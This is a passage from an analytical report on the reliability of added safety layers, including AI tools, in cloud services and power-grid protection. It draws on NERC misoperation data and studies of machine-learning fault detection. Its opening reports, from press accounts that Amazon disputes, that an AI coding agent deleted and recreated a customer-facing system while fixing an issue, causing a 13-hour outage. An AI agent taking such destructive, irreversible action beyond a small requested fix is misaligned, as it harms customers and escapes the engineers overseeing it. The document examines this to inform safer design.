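None of these companies has published an account of a 2026 outage in which AI for detecting or repairing faults was the cause. The closest case dates from December 2025. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* cites a Financial Times report that AWS engineers had let Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software, make certain changes to a system that customers use. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that the system helped customers manage their costs. Amazon employees also described a second incident, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention.

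Amazon rejects this account. It told Reuters that the event was brief and that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes Amazon as saying that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

The two versions, one from unnamed employees and the other from a company statement, are partly compatible. Amazon is right that nobody should have been able to delete the system so easily, whatever tool they were using. But an engineer asked to fix a small problem would rarely start by deleting everything, and an agent can act before a person has time to object. Whether the agent was to blame depends on how often engineers with the same permissions would have done the same, and nobody has published anything on that.

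Either way, Kiro was making changes when it caused the interruption, and it is unclear from the reports whether it was responding to a fault. It was not a standing layer like the Enactors or the health checks. The employee who mentioned resolving an issue without intervention describes something closer to automatic repair. If that description is accurate, the incident is an early example of an AI layer adding to *c*, though it was far smaller than the outages of October and November 2025.

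### Successes that go unreported

Companies write about their backup layers after a large failure. They don't investigate when a health check removes a dead machine or an Enactor takes over from a stopped one, so their reports leave out the times the layers worked. The nuclear histories have the same gap, but it matters more for networks, because network automation acts far more often than a nuclear command has to assess a warning.

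Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told the House committee that CrowdStrike releases 10 to 12 of these updates every day, or about 4,000 a year. He claimed that over a decade they had protected customers from millions of threats "without such an incident". If the release rate was constant, the outage was one failure in about 40,000 updates. That is a low failure rate, but it doesn't settle whether the layer did more good than harm, since a single failure reached 8.5 million machines.

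As a rough break-even estimate, if each attack Falcon stops would have disabled 1,000 computers for as long as the July outage did, Falcon would have to stop 8,500 such attacks in ten years, or 850 a year, to make up for that one day. If "millions" of threats means two million, about one in 235 would have to be an attack of that size. Nobody outside the company can check whether that is true, and the word "threat" may cover everything from a serious intrusion to junk software. Fewer stopped attacks would be enough if some would have done worse than disable computers, for example by stealing data, but attacks that a customer's other defences would have stopped anyway should not count.

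The public record of failures is also incomplete. AWS issued a long public summary of its October outage, but the Financial Times reported that AWS described the Kiro incident only in an internal document. If companies treat smaller incidents with AI tools this way, the lack of published reports of outages caused by AI repair is weak evidence that such outages are rare.

The companies are still strikingly candid about large outages, and parts of what they publish can be checked. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, independently observed the November errors. Its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that servers were failing to process requests while the connections to them still worked, but it had to rely on Cloudflare for the cause. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) took its figure of 8.5 million devices from Microsoft's estimate, so it does not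 independently confirm that number.

The published details also contain small errors. Cloudflare's repair plan gives the length of the November failure as about two hours and ten minutes, but the timeline in its first account covers three hours. Tuber and Trumic give the length of the February outage as 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour longer than their timeline from the first withdrawal to the last repair. Because of these errors, the companies' other figures are probably best treated as approximate.

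A company could close much of the gap by publishing counts of what its layers do on ordinary days. AWS could report how many machines its health checks removed in a year and how many of those were healthy. Cloudflare comes closest. It reports that one of its systems went through more than 50 staged releases in one week of 2026, but not how many of them the safeguards stopped or how many of those stops were mistakes.

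## Operating records of automatic protection on power grids

Network companies rarely publish how often their backup layers work, but the owners of North America's high-voltage grid must keep records that come close to such a count. When automatic protection disconnects a line, transformer or generator, the owner must determine whether it should have done so and report any mistake to NERC. The protection equipment consists of relays with fixed settings and the sensors, batteries and communication links that serve them. None of it uses machine learning, so the records are only indirect evidence about AI layers.

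### What counts as a misoperation

NERC defines a misoperation as the failure of a "Composite Protection System" to operate as intended, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025). ReliabilityFirst oversees grid reliability around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic. Protection can fail to trip, trip late or trip needlessly, either during a short circuit or without one. Equipment owners submit their cases every quarter, and engineers from the region's companies review them. The data are imperfect because owners who later find the true cause sometimes forget to update the record.

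The word "composite" covers all the relays that together protect one piece of equipment. If a line has two relays and one fails during a short circuit while the other trips on time, the owner has no misoperation to report. If one of them trips the line needlessly, the owner has to report it even though the other relay worked correctly. The count therefore includes false trips by any relay, but missed trips only when every relay on the line failed. Nobody can calculate a common-cause fraction from it, because it leaves out the cases in which one relay failed and a backup worked.

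The count of misoperations also excludes cases where devices work as intended but still disturb the grid. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's review of 2025, mentions two occasions that year when data centres cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW. If their equipment was following its settings, as it was in July 2024, neither event was a misoperation. A disconnection in Spain at a voltage where the rules allowed it was not a misoperation either.

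### The rate since 2020

NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing the number of misoperations by the number of times protection operated. The rates below are calculated from the counts for the United States and Canada in its *State of Reliability* (2025).

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
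| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

In 2024, protection operated correctly about 17 times for each misoperation. NERC found the fall in the misoperation rate, the share of operations that were misoperations, statistically significant. Most of the improvement in 2024 came from an 8% rise in operations, while misoperations fell by 3%. With the same number of operations as in 2023, the rate would have been about 6.1%. Operations usually increase when there is more lightning and more branches fall on lines, so a stormy year can lower the rate even if relays perform no better.

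In the northeastern region, the share of protection system operations that were misoperations rose from 8.3% to 12.3% in a year. Total operations fell, probably because of better weather and tree-trimming, while misoperations increased because of flooding, repeated failures of the same equipment and a change in one company's reporting criteria.

More recent regional figures suggest that misoperation rates changed little in 2025. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Jake Bernhagen of the Midwest Reliability Organization reports a rate of nearly 6% for its region in 2024, the lowest in six years, and says he expected a similar rate for 2025. In the western region, WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 4.5% for all of 2024.

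The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In ReliabilityFirst's region, the misoperation rate on 500 kV and 765 kV equipment ranged from about 12% to about 30% between 2020 and 2024, far above the 4% to 10% at 138 kV. The higher-voltage lines have few faults, so a handful of misoperations produces a high rate. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) also divides by the number of lines and transformers. By that measure, western equipment at 400 to 599 kV had 1.9 misoperations a year per hundred elements, compared with 2.8 for equipment at 100 to 199 kV. Estimating *c* in the inequality requires a yearly rate of this kind.

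### False trips outnumber missed ones

Most misoperations are false trips. *NERC MISOPS*, a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, found that they were by far the leading category. False trips are expected to dominate where either of two relays can open the breaker.

On the western grid, protection operated 1,223 times in the last quarter of 2025, with 53 misoperations. Six were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a short circuit, so protection missed or was late for roughly one event in 200. The other 47 were mostly or entirely needless trips. WECC considered six unusually high and planned to investigate, so the usual rate of missed or late trips is probably lower.

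Suppose every western line and transformer received an extra layer that could trip it independently and made as many false trips as the existing protection. In such a quarter, the extra layers would add 47 false trips and prevent at most six missed ones. They would reduce accidents only if a missed trip were at least eight times as likely as a false one to lead to an accident. WECC says missed trips are more serious because the fault stays on the grid longer and relays at other stations have to clear it, but it does not say how much more serious.

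NERC's impact score rates each misoperation by voltage, equipment, cause and category. It runs only from 0.30 to 1.0, so the worst possible misoperation scores just over three times the mildest. The score is a weighted index for ranking cases, and NERC does not present it as the probability of an accident.

A utility could instead require the new layer to confirm each trip, since there are many more false trips than missed trips to prevent. If the layer blocked half of the false trips, it would remove about 23 in the quarter. But if it also wrongly blocked one in 200 of the roughly 1,170 correct trips, it would add about six missed trips, doubling their number. To avoid this, it would have to be right about real faults well over 99.5% of the time.

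### Wrong settings

Between 2019 and 2023, according to NERC's *BES Protection System Misoperation Reduction Workshop* (2024), incorrect settings caused 1,378 of 5,976 protection misoperations, or 23%, more than any other category. Relay failures came next with 17%. People's mistakes caused 41% in total, counting incorrect settings, faulty logic, faulty designs and "as-left" errors, which workers leave behind after installing or maintaining equipment. Failures of relays, sensing circuits, power supplies and communication links caused about as many, 42%, and the remaining cases were unexplained or miscellaneous.

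Configuration matters more in the West, where incorrect settings caused 88 misoperations in 2024, up from 55 the year before, although the overall misoperation rate was the lowest in five years. WECC suggests that unfamiliar new relays and the loss of experienced staff may be responsible. All 104 misoperations due to settings, logic or design involved microprocessor relays, which run software and have far more functions to configure than older electromechanical relays. Utilities now use microprocessor relays very widely, so this is limited evidence that they are more prone to such errors. NERC warned its workshop against comparing technologies without knowing how many of each are in service. Around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic, broken equipment caused slightly more misoperations than human error did.

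Wrong settings are also more prominent in the larger disturbances that NERC analyses individually, where they were the reason given for 78 (39%) of the 198 events since 2019 that involved misoperations. This may be because a wrong setting often shows up only under the unusual currents and voltages of a disturbance, or because an engineer repeated the same mistake on several relays. NERC's analysts traced these events mainly to incomplete or incorrect engineering designs and concluded that individual slips were not a main contributor. If so, better checking of designs would help more than greater care by technicians.

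A relay's setting can also become wrong when the load on its line changes. The American and Canadian task force that investigated the 2003 blackout described how the November 1965 blackout began. A backup relay in Ontario opened one of five lines carrying power from a generating station towards Toronto, because its setting was too low for the power the line was then carrying. The other four lines tripped within about two and a half seconds, and some 30 million people lost power. No short circuit had occurred, so the backup relay itself started the accident, as Sagan argued backups can, although the failure spread only because the lines were too heavily loaded to take over from one another.

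Engineers would have to choose settings for an AI layer too, such as the score at which it trips, as well as its training data. Experience with microprocessor relays suggests that they would make mistakes in these choices, particularly in the first years, but it provides no estimate of how many.

### Hidden failures

In the 1990s the power engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp drew attention to what they called hidden failures. These are permanent defects in a relay or its supporting equipment that have no effect until another event on the grid, when they make the relay wrongly disconnect equipment.

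Lines with a blocking scheme provide a simple example of how a failure in protection equipment can stay hidden. A relay at one end can detect a short circuit ahead of it but may not be able to tell whether the fault is on its own line or just beyond the far end. If the fault is beyond the far end, the relay there sends a signal that stops the first one from tripping. If the signalling equipment failed, nobody could notice for months because there would be nothing to block. If lightning then struck the next line, no signal would arrive, and the first relay would disconnect a healthy line just as its neighbour went out of service.

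Misoperation records contain many defects that could stay hidden until another fault exposes them. ReliabilityFirst lists test switches left open, wiring errors, settings loaded into the wrong relay, and grounds left on the carrier equipment that sends signals along the line. These as-left errors, which remain after work on the equipment is finished, caused 602 misoperations across North America between 2019 and 2023. Communication failures caused another 576. The records do not show how many of these defects were discovered only because another fault occurred.

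Hidden failures raise *p*, the chance in the break-even formula that a false trip becomes an accident, because they cause false trips when the grid has already lost a line. Suppose that 2% of lines have a hidden defect, and that each short circuit exposes the relays on six neighbouring lines. If the defects are independent, at least one healthy line will trip along with the faulty one in about 11% of short circuits, and two or more will in about 0.6%.

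More thorough testing can find some of these defects. For lines whose relays exchange signals, WECC recommends satellite-synchronised tests, in which engineers simulate the same fault at both ends of the line at the same instant. But testing also has risks. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, told NERC's 2024 workshop that people had set off 218 reliability incidents in six years. Relay maintenance, testing and trip checks were among the most common activities under way when the incidents happened. Testing twice as often, which seemed to have little downside in the earlier calculation, would also give workers more chances to disconnect something by accident.

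Bonneville also described repeated misoperations of one model of breaker-failure relay. This backup device acts when a breaker has received a command to open but current is still flowing. It disconnects everything around the faulty breaker, so a false trip can take out several pieces of equipment at once. After these relays and another older type misoperated at several sites, Bonneville identified eight substations where the risk was highest and began emergency replacements. The relays are a clear field example of an added layer contributing to *c*, but Bonneville did not say how often they had correctly isolated a stuck breaker.

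### Relays in large disturbances

Phadke and Thorp cited a review that found relays had played some part in about three quarters of major North American disturbances in the mid-1980s. More recent figures are lower. Of the 60 transmission-related events in 2024 that were serious enough for NERC's formal analysis, 34 (57%) involved misoperations, compared with 46 of 70 (66%) in 2023. NERC's workshop gave a lower share, 29% of 672 events since 2019, but that total includes other kinds of event, such as the loss of control-room monitoring.

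The high percentages partly reflect how NERC selects events. One of its main categories covers unexpected outages, "contrary to design", of three or more facilities from a common disturbance. Protection normally limits a fault to one or two pieces of equipment, so a misoperation is often the reason when three or more go out unexpectedly. The percentages leave out thousands of faults that relays cleared properly. They are evidence that protection often makes a disturbance larger, but don't measure how often it starts one.

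The danger of a single misoperation is better measured by the share of misoperations that lead to events. There were 1,085 misoperations in 2024, and 34 events involved at least one. If each of those events began with a misoperation, about one misoperation in 32 led to an event. Most of these events were much less serious than blackouts. WECC says that events in the more severe categories typically occur less than once a year in the West, where protection misoperates about 210 times a year. Even if misoperations caused all of those severe events, fewer than one misoperation in 200 would have led to one.

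This figure is close to the one in 200 assumed earlier for illustration, but it is an upper limit on an average over all conditions. It also comes from a grid whose operators keep enough margin to survive the loss of a line. If they reduced that margin because a new layer had been added, the figure would no longer apply.

### Remedial action schemes

Planners sometimes reduce the margin in this way. A remedial action scheme is a conventional rule-based system that detects conditions planners have specified in advance, such as the loss of a particular line, and automatically disconnects generators or customers before the remaining lines overload. Utilities often install these schemes so that existing lines can carry more power, which makes them the best available field test of overcompensation.

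Suppose that two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW. Without an automatic scheme, operators have to limit the total to 1,000 MW, so that losing one line is harmless because the other can carry everything. With a scheme that cuts 800 MW of generation as soon as either line opens, they can send 1,800 MW. If the pair has two line failures a year and the scheme fails to act 1% of the time, the surviving line will face 1,800 MW about once in 50 years and will probably trip as well.

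With a second channel and a β of 10%, the scheme would fail as rarely as the pair of relays described earlier. The dangerous overload would then occur about once in 460 years, which is still more often than without the scheme. The utility accepts the extra risk in return for 800 MW of capacity that might otherwise require a new line.

This is overcompensation, but unlike the managers in Sagan's account of *Challenger*, who felt safer because a backup existed, the planners do it openly and can calculate the risk. NERC's standard for these schemes requires planners to evaluate each one at least every five years. Unless a scheme has limited impact, they must consider what would happen if a single component failed or made the scheme act needlessly.

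In 1996, P. M. Anderson and B. K. LeReverend surveyed the industry's experience with automatic protection schemes for two international engineering associations, IEEE and CIGRE. The survey covered 111 schemes, and their most common action was disconnecting generators. Utilities in several countries were therefore already relying on these schemes by the mid-1990s. The survey can't be used to determine whether the schemes led to more blackouts, because that would require the loading and outage history of comparable lines without them. An international survey by Vahid Madani and colleagues, published in 2010, has the same limitation.

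On 8 September 2011, a blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and northwestern Mexico, eleven minutes after a major line tripped. According to the inquiry by FERC and NERC staff, an automatic scheme protecting a smaller line disconnected generators in Mexico that were helping to supply the San Diego area. More power then had to come from the north, and when the current on that route passed its limit, another automatic scheme, at the San Onofre nuclear plant, cut the route. The inquiry found that planners had not properly studied either scheme's effect on the wider grid. The blackout is strong evidence of interactive complexity but weak evidence of overcompensation, because operators that day did not know how close the grid was to its limits and had not chosen to rely on the schemes.

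Remedial action schemes therefore show that *d′* rises in practice, but it is still unknown whether it rises enough to cancel the benefit of the layer. NERC treats a scheme's misoperation as a reportable event, but it excludes these schemes from its ordinary misoperation rate, and its workshop gave no separate count of their misoperations.

NERC shares some of Perrow's concern about complexity. In its 2025 report, it warns that automated tools and modern relays are creating "an increasing web of rules, algorithms, and interdependencies". Yet the misoperation rate fell over the years the report covers. Better engineering may have outweighed the added complexity, or the complexity may cause harm through interactions like those of 2011, which a count of individual misoperations would mostly miss.

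### What a trial of an AI layer could measure

The existing records cannot show what one additional AI layer would do. NERC's ten cause categories describe the faults of conventional equipment, and if a trained model tripped a line for no discernible reason, the event would probably be recorded as "unknown/unexplainable". ReliabilityFirst worries particularly about that category, because an undiagnosed problem is likely to recur. The records also contain nothing about alarms that operators ignored or acted on wrongly, so they provide no evidence about shirking. NERC (2026) planned to publish the first of a series of annual in-depth reports on misoperations by the end of 2026. These would help protection engineers learn from individual cases, but NERC does not intend them to provide statistics.

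A utility could add an AI layer to some of its lines and compare them with the rest, but missed trips are too rare for a small trial. WECC counts about 8,000 lines and transformers in the West. At the unusually high rate of late 2025, they would have about 24 missed or slow trips a year during short circuits, so 100 lines and transformers would have about one every three years. A trial of that size would take more than thirty years to record ten events that the new layer might have caught.

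The utility would notice false trips sooner. The same hundred lines and transformers would normally have about two misoperations of other kinds a year, most of them false trips. If the new layer falsely tripped each one once every two years, as in the earlier example, it would add 50 a year, and the utility would know within months. If it added only one a year, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance for a long time.

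## Tests and official assessments of AI layers for grids

Most AI tools now on power grids could not cause a false trip, because they are not connected to a breaker. The fullest public accounts, from August and September 2025, describe many tools that advise people, some that raise alarms and only a few that act on equipment. They leave out anything utilities have installed since.

### Tools that advise or raise alarms

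According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator uses machine learning mainly for forecasting. One tool predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and another predicts how much power large flexible loads will draw. Both update every hour and forecast up to a week ahead. None of the current uses ERCOT lists can trip or control equipment.

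The forecasting tools have some redundancy because they average seven models. Most are variants of the decision tree, and they presumably learn from the same operating data. If so, averaging them would remove less error than averaging seven independent models, as happened with the small language models described earlier. ERCOT also runs a neural network for some extreme weather. Using a different kind of model there is sensible, but ERCOT does not report how often the two kinds disagree.

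Another machine-learning tool looks for errors in market prices. Most such errors come from wrong data entering the program that decides how much each power station should produce, and the existing rule-based checks could miss some of them for more than six months. ERCOT describes the detector as deployed in one place and as still in development in another. Either way, it reports to staff who check prices afterwards, so a false alarm would waste their time but not affect the grid.

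*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), written at Idaho National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, surveys current uses of AI. California's grid operator is testing an assistant that picks out the important parts of outage reports, which operators otherwise read themselves under time pressure. The operator of a large grid in the central United States is developing software to speed up studies of new power stations. PJM (2024) concluded from its own trials that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". *AI in Power Systems* (ISON, 2024), a brief from a network of grid operators, likewise treats AI as decision support for operations and planning.

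Tools like these leave *c* close to zero, but operators can still shirk. An operator who used to read every outage report may start reading only the extract, and the change will look like a success because the workload will have fallen.

### Learned layers that act

*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by PSRC, the relaying committee of the engineering association IEEE, explains how one machine-learning layer already helps a relay decide when to reconnect a line. A high-voltage line has three conductors, called phases. When one of them short-circuits to the ground, a relay can open that phase alone and reconnect it, typically in less than a second. But the two live phases can keep a weak arc burning on the open one. If the relay reconnects too early, the short circuit returns and the protection disconnects the line.

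The manufacturer therefore added a neural network of only nine neurons that estimates from the voltage on the open phase whether the arc has gone out. The engineers trained it mostly on simulations, plus a large number of recordings from customers' lines. The relay weighs the network's output together with those of conventional rules applied to the same voltage.

This layer has authority only within narrow limits. It cannot open a breaker on a healthy line, and its worst mistake is to let the relay reconnect onto an arc that is still burning. The conventional rules make that less likely, except when the voltage reading is wrong, since they all depend on it. In one of PSRC's examples, detecting the end of the arc could have cut the wait before reconnecting from 1.2 seconds to 0.5. A utility that shortens the wait for this reason uses the detector's added safety to run closer to the limit,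 which is overcompensation on a very small scale. PSRC shows three recordings in which the network judged the arc correctly, but gives no error rate from the field.

PSRC's other example in use shows the value of having a person with time to check the software's output. After a blackout in Colombia in which a relay had failed to trip, a utility used optimisation software to choose new settings. The software searches by trial and error and does not learn from data, so it is not an AI layer in the sense used here. It scored its best proposal at 50.2%, against 27.8% for a conventional alternative. Engineers then analysed the proposed settings and found that they would make the relay react instantly to some short circuits at the next substation, beyond the line it protected. The final settings included a 0.1-second delay. Software of this kind addresses a real weakness, because wrong settings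 are the largest single cause of misoperations in North America, but here it could have added another wrong setting.

Stewart and colleagues write that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous control by AI. Their main example of success is Entergy Louisiana, where software uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are about to fail. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. These figures come from company and trade accounts, which mix early transformer replacement, a form of maintenance, with automatic rerouting of power, a form of control. The figures also cover only benefits, and nobody can estimate *c* without a count of needless switching.

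Some California utilities use models to detect fire risk near power lines, and a warning can trigger a disconnection. False trips are hard to define here because if a utility disconnects a line on a dry, windy day and no fire starts, nobody can tell whether the line would have sparked. A detector that disconnected lines far too often could therefore look very successful.

Stewart and colleagues also list "autonomous grid control" as a use of AI and name a product from Google's Tapestry project, which they list under planning studies as well. This listing does not show that any utility lets the software change relay settings without a person involved.

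None of these accounts describes a learned detector or controller wrongly tripping grid equipment. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because few learned layers have the authority to trip anything, their owners mostly publicise successes, and NERC has no category for trips caused by a trained model. A better-documented error of this kind occurred on a computer network, where Cloudflare's bot detector blocked real visitors when it lost its input file.

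### A fault detector with missing measurements

Researchers have tested learned fault detection far more often than utilities have installed it. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) examined how much accuracy such a model loses when measurements are missing. They report that their group's earlier review found that most studies assumed ideal measurements, and that results were hard to compare because data and scoring were inconsistent.

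The team simulated 9,023 short circuits on a small 90 kV grid with eight relays. Each relay measured current and voltage on all three phases 6,400 times a second, which gave 48 streams of data. A small neural network had to identify the type of short circuit, or report that there was none, and estimate its distance along the line. The researchers measured identification with an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They measured the distance estimates by their average error as a percentage of the line's length.

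| Missing data | Fault type (F1) | Average location error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 7.8% |
| All currents | 0.990 | 13.4% |
| All voltages | 0.990 | 20.6% |
| One phase | 0.85 to 0.87 | about 9.8% |
| Everything from the most important substation | about 0.985 or higher | 15.9% |
| All but 100 measurements a second | 0.894 | 14.7% |

The model identified the type of short circuit almost as well without any voltage readings, but much less well when it lost one phase. The type depends mainly on which phases are involved, and the model works it out by comparing all three. It can do this using only currents, but not using only two phases. Estimating the distance to the fault requires voltage, because voltage and current together indicate how much line lies between the relay and the fault.

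Without voltages, the model's location error was 20.6%, only slightly better than a fixed guess. If short circuits were spread evenly along the line, always guessing the middle would be wrong by about 25% on average. But blanking out all the data for up to 20 milliseconds barely affected either job.

It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers trained a new network for each kind of missing data. If they did, the scores measure how much information the remaining sensors provide, and a network trained on complete data could do much worse when a sensor fails in service. The near-perfect score without any voltages suggests that they did, since a network that had learned to rely on voltages would probably have scored poorly without them.

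The study also provides little evidence about false trips. Oelhaf and colleagues kept only the 80 milliseconds on either side of each short circuit, so every example of a healthy grid comes from just before a fault. They did not test ordinary events that can resemble faults, such as switching on a large transformer, and they list the restriction to short circuits as a limitation. They also used only one grid layout and simulated data.

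### The same sensors as the relay

In this study, the model's data came from the relays. Each relay sent its measurements to a substation, which forwarded them to a control centre. A model connected this way has the weakness described earlier, because it shares the relays' current and voltage transformers. It also adds a communication link that a relay beside the line does not need.

The model reads many relays at once, so losing any single relay changed its fault-type score by no more than 0.5%. The other seven had recorded the same disturbance. Losing the central substation's data, however, doubled the model's location error. Such a model could be a good backup when one relay breaks down but a poor one when a sensing error affects the whole substation.

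A model that ignores the relays' settings could avoid engineers' mistakes in configuring them. It would still be vulnerable to wiring left in the wrong state after maintenance, and more vulnerable than the relays to communication failures.

PSRC raises a more basic doubt. A relay already looks for patterns in current and voltage and compares them with thresholds. The committee questions why a trained model that uses the same patterns would do better where they have failed, and why anyone should expect patterns with no clear link to the physics to hold in new conditions. In the terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, the committee suspects that situations that are hard for the relay will also be hard for its AI backup.

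AI can complement conventional relays for some kinds of fault. When a broken conductor falls on dry ground, so little current may flow that a conventional relay ignores it, though the line can start a fire or kill someone. Engineers demonstrated a neural network for detecting such faults in New York State as early as 1991. Conventional theory describes these faults poorly, so the model and the relay would have different hard cases. PSRC recommends using AI mainly to complement conventional protection in such gaps, and criticises the many papers that propose replacing relays that work well.

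### Too few real faults

Training a model takes examples of faults, and serious faults are rare on any one line. PSRC cites China's State Grid, which had about 2,000 faults on some 620,000 km of high-voltage line, or one a year for every 310 km. At that rate, a 50 km line would have a fault about every six years, and collecting 100 examples from it would take more than 600 years.

Developers can borrow fault recordings from other lines, whose faults may look different, or simulate as many faults as they like. Stewart and colleagues warn that simulations leave out unusual cases the researcher didn't think of, and estimate that simulated data are typically off by around 10%. PSRC notes that real faults often look different from simulated ones. Conventional relays also fail on unfamiliar faults, but in ways that engineers can usually predict and correct.

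The shortage of fault data probably makes AI layers more alike. Since no utility has enough faults to train a model for each line, vendors will tend to train one model on pooled or simulated data and sell it widely. Any gap in the simulation would then affect every line that uses the model, and one disturbance could mislead many copies at once, as one sequence of voltage dips did with the data centres' counters in Virginia. Stewart and colleagues report that smaller utilities usually buy their digital tools from outside suppliers, which would also make the layers more alike.

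Scarce data also make high accuracy hard to verify and easy to misread. PSRC warns that an AI scheme with a 99.9% success rate would still cause dozens of errors a day across a major grid. PSRC must be counting every judgement the scheme makes, including those on disturbances it should ignore, because NERC's figures show that protection in North America operated only 19,370 times in 2024, and a 0.1% error rate on those operations would mean about 19 errors in the whole year. A vendor could quote 99.9% across all its scheme's judgements and seem to beat relays whose misoperation rate is 5.6%, while causing many times more false trips.

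### Separate equipment and different designs

PSRC asks utilities to provide redundant computers, networks and sensors wherever an AI failure could endanger the grid. Separate sensors reduce common-mode failure by lowering *s*, the share of missed events that the new layer also misses. The committee's examples don't include power supplies but should, because a relay and a computer on the same battery will both fail if the battery does. Redundancy also adds equipment to install and maintain, and workers sometimes leave errors behind after maintenance.

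Redundant computers do not help if they run the same model, since, as PSRC observes of software in general, identical copies add no reliability.

Since 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required designers of digital safety systems for reactors to consider what would happen if one software fault disabled all the identical channels. If the plant could not cope, they must provide a different means of doing the same job. In 2023 the commissioners also allowed designers to use risk analysis to justify other solutions. The approach does not depend on an estimate of β, which nobody has for a trained model.

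A grid planner could ask the same question about AI layers, but would have to ask it about two kinds of failure. If every copy of an added model missed the next fault, the relays would still protect the grid as well as before. If every copy tripped at once, the grid could collapse. Reactor designers worry more about protection that fails to act, since shutting down is usually the safe response to a doubtful signal. A grid has no equivalent safe response, so for AI layers, testing for the second failure matters more.

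Neither separate sensors nor diversity reduces shirking or overcompensation. They may even encourage both, because an operator has better reason to trust an independent backup.

### Limits on authority

Stewart and colleagues propose giving software less autonomy where a mistake could do more harm. They suggest that autonomous protection may need a conventional fallback and a way for people to take over, while software that writes customers' energy reports can have more autonomy. They also describe a hybrid system in which a neural network proposes an action and a calculation based on grid physics checks it before it is carried out.

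Such a check would stop an action that would overload a neighbouring line or push the voltage out of range, which lowers *p*, the chance that a false trip becomes an accident. It would not stop the needless disconnection of a lightly loaded line, since that breaks no physical limit. The check can also only be as good as the grid model it uses.

A utility could also cap how many lines the AI layers may trip in a given period, as AWS now limits how fast failed health checks can remove machines. Grid operators already plan to survive the loss of one line. If the AI layers could open only one before a person had to approve the next, even a mistake shared by a hundred copies would not exceed that loss. The cap would have to count lines already out of service, because a storm might have taken one out first. It would also block some correct trips during a storm, though the relays could still make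 them.

Limiting the AI layer to alarms removes most of *c* but does nothing about shirking. Stewart and colleagues worry that people may stop understanding the system on which the AI depends. Operators who no longer understand that system are poorly placed to reject bad advice. ERCOT considers large language models too unreliable for some critical applications, yet suggests that they could recommend cutting off customers in an emergency. With only a minute or two to decide, an operator would probably have to accept or ignore such a recommendation without checking it.

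ERCOT hopes software that explains its reasoning will help. Explanations could let an operator spot a mistake, such as a warning based on one faulty sensor. They could also make wrong advice more convincing. ERCOT discusses explanation largely as a way to build trust, but operators need to know when to distrust imperfect software.

### A safe state on failure

Unlike a relay, an added AI layer can usually fail safely, because it can stop sending output and leave the existing protection to operate. Stewart and colleagues recommend that AI systems switch to backup data or gradually reduce their role when a data source fails, and that software flag any input outside the range of its training data.

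This works well for faults that are easy to recognise. Software can detect a missing phase, and a fault classifier that loses as much accuracy as the one in the simulated grid should then withdraw. A disturbance is much harder to recognise when each reading is plausible by itself and only the combination is new. The model may then give a wrong answer with high confidence and never enter its safe state.

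Operators also need to know when the layer has withdrawn, because they receive no alerts in that case, just as when it has found no problems. A regular test signal would show the difference, but only for the kinds of failure the test covers.

An AI layer can safely withdraw only if the grid is still running as it did before the layer was added. Suppose a planner raises a line's limit from 1,000 MW to 1,100 MW because an AI layer now monitors it. If the layer withdraws when the line is at its new limit, the line is carrying 10% more than the old protection was meant to allow, and operators must reduce the load quickly or accept the risk. Overcompensation therefore removes the safe state, even if the layer works as intended.

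### Trials without control

The most useful way to estimate *c* is to run the layer without connecting it to the breaker and record what it would have done. PSRC advises utilities to start with non-critical equipment, expand slowly and keep comparing the AI with a conventional method. The central US grid operator plans something similar for its planning software. Developers of new power stations will still be able to choose the conventional study, which gives a baseline for comparison.

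A one-year trial on 17 lines would be enough to test a layer against the break-even rate in the earlier example, 0.18 false trips per line per year. At that rate, the lines would have about three false trips in a year, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. A year without a false trip would therefore be reasonable evidence that the layer was below the break-even rate. The lines should be far apart, because if the same storms reach all 17, the trial provides less evidence than this calculation assumes.

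PSRC also recommends testing at least two critical scenarios with real data, which is a very low minimum. A model that failed on three quarters of such scenarios would still have about a 6% chance of passing both. The committee adds that complex applications may need many more scenarios, and that AI methods need far more test cases than the thousands engineers use for conventional relays. Utilities could get some of those cases by replaying recordings of past misoperations from their own archives, provided that the developers had not used them for training.

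Retraining the AI layer partly restarts its trial. ERCOT expects its models to need continual tuning because the grid keeps changing. If a utility retrained the layer every three months, it would need about 67 lines to collect the same evidence about each version before replacing it. Fixed relay settings also become outdated, but when engineers update them, they know which numbers they changed.

A trial in which the AI layer has no control over the grid cannot measure changes in behaviour, because nobody relies on the layer yet. Operators would start checking less carefully, and planners would start loading lines more heavily, only after the trial, when the utility had good evidence that the layer worked. An experiment with control-room staff could at least estimate shirking, for example by comparing how many staged faults they find with and without the software.

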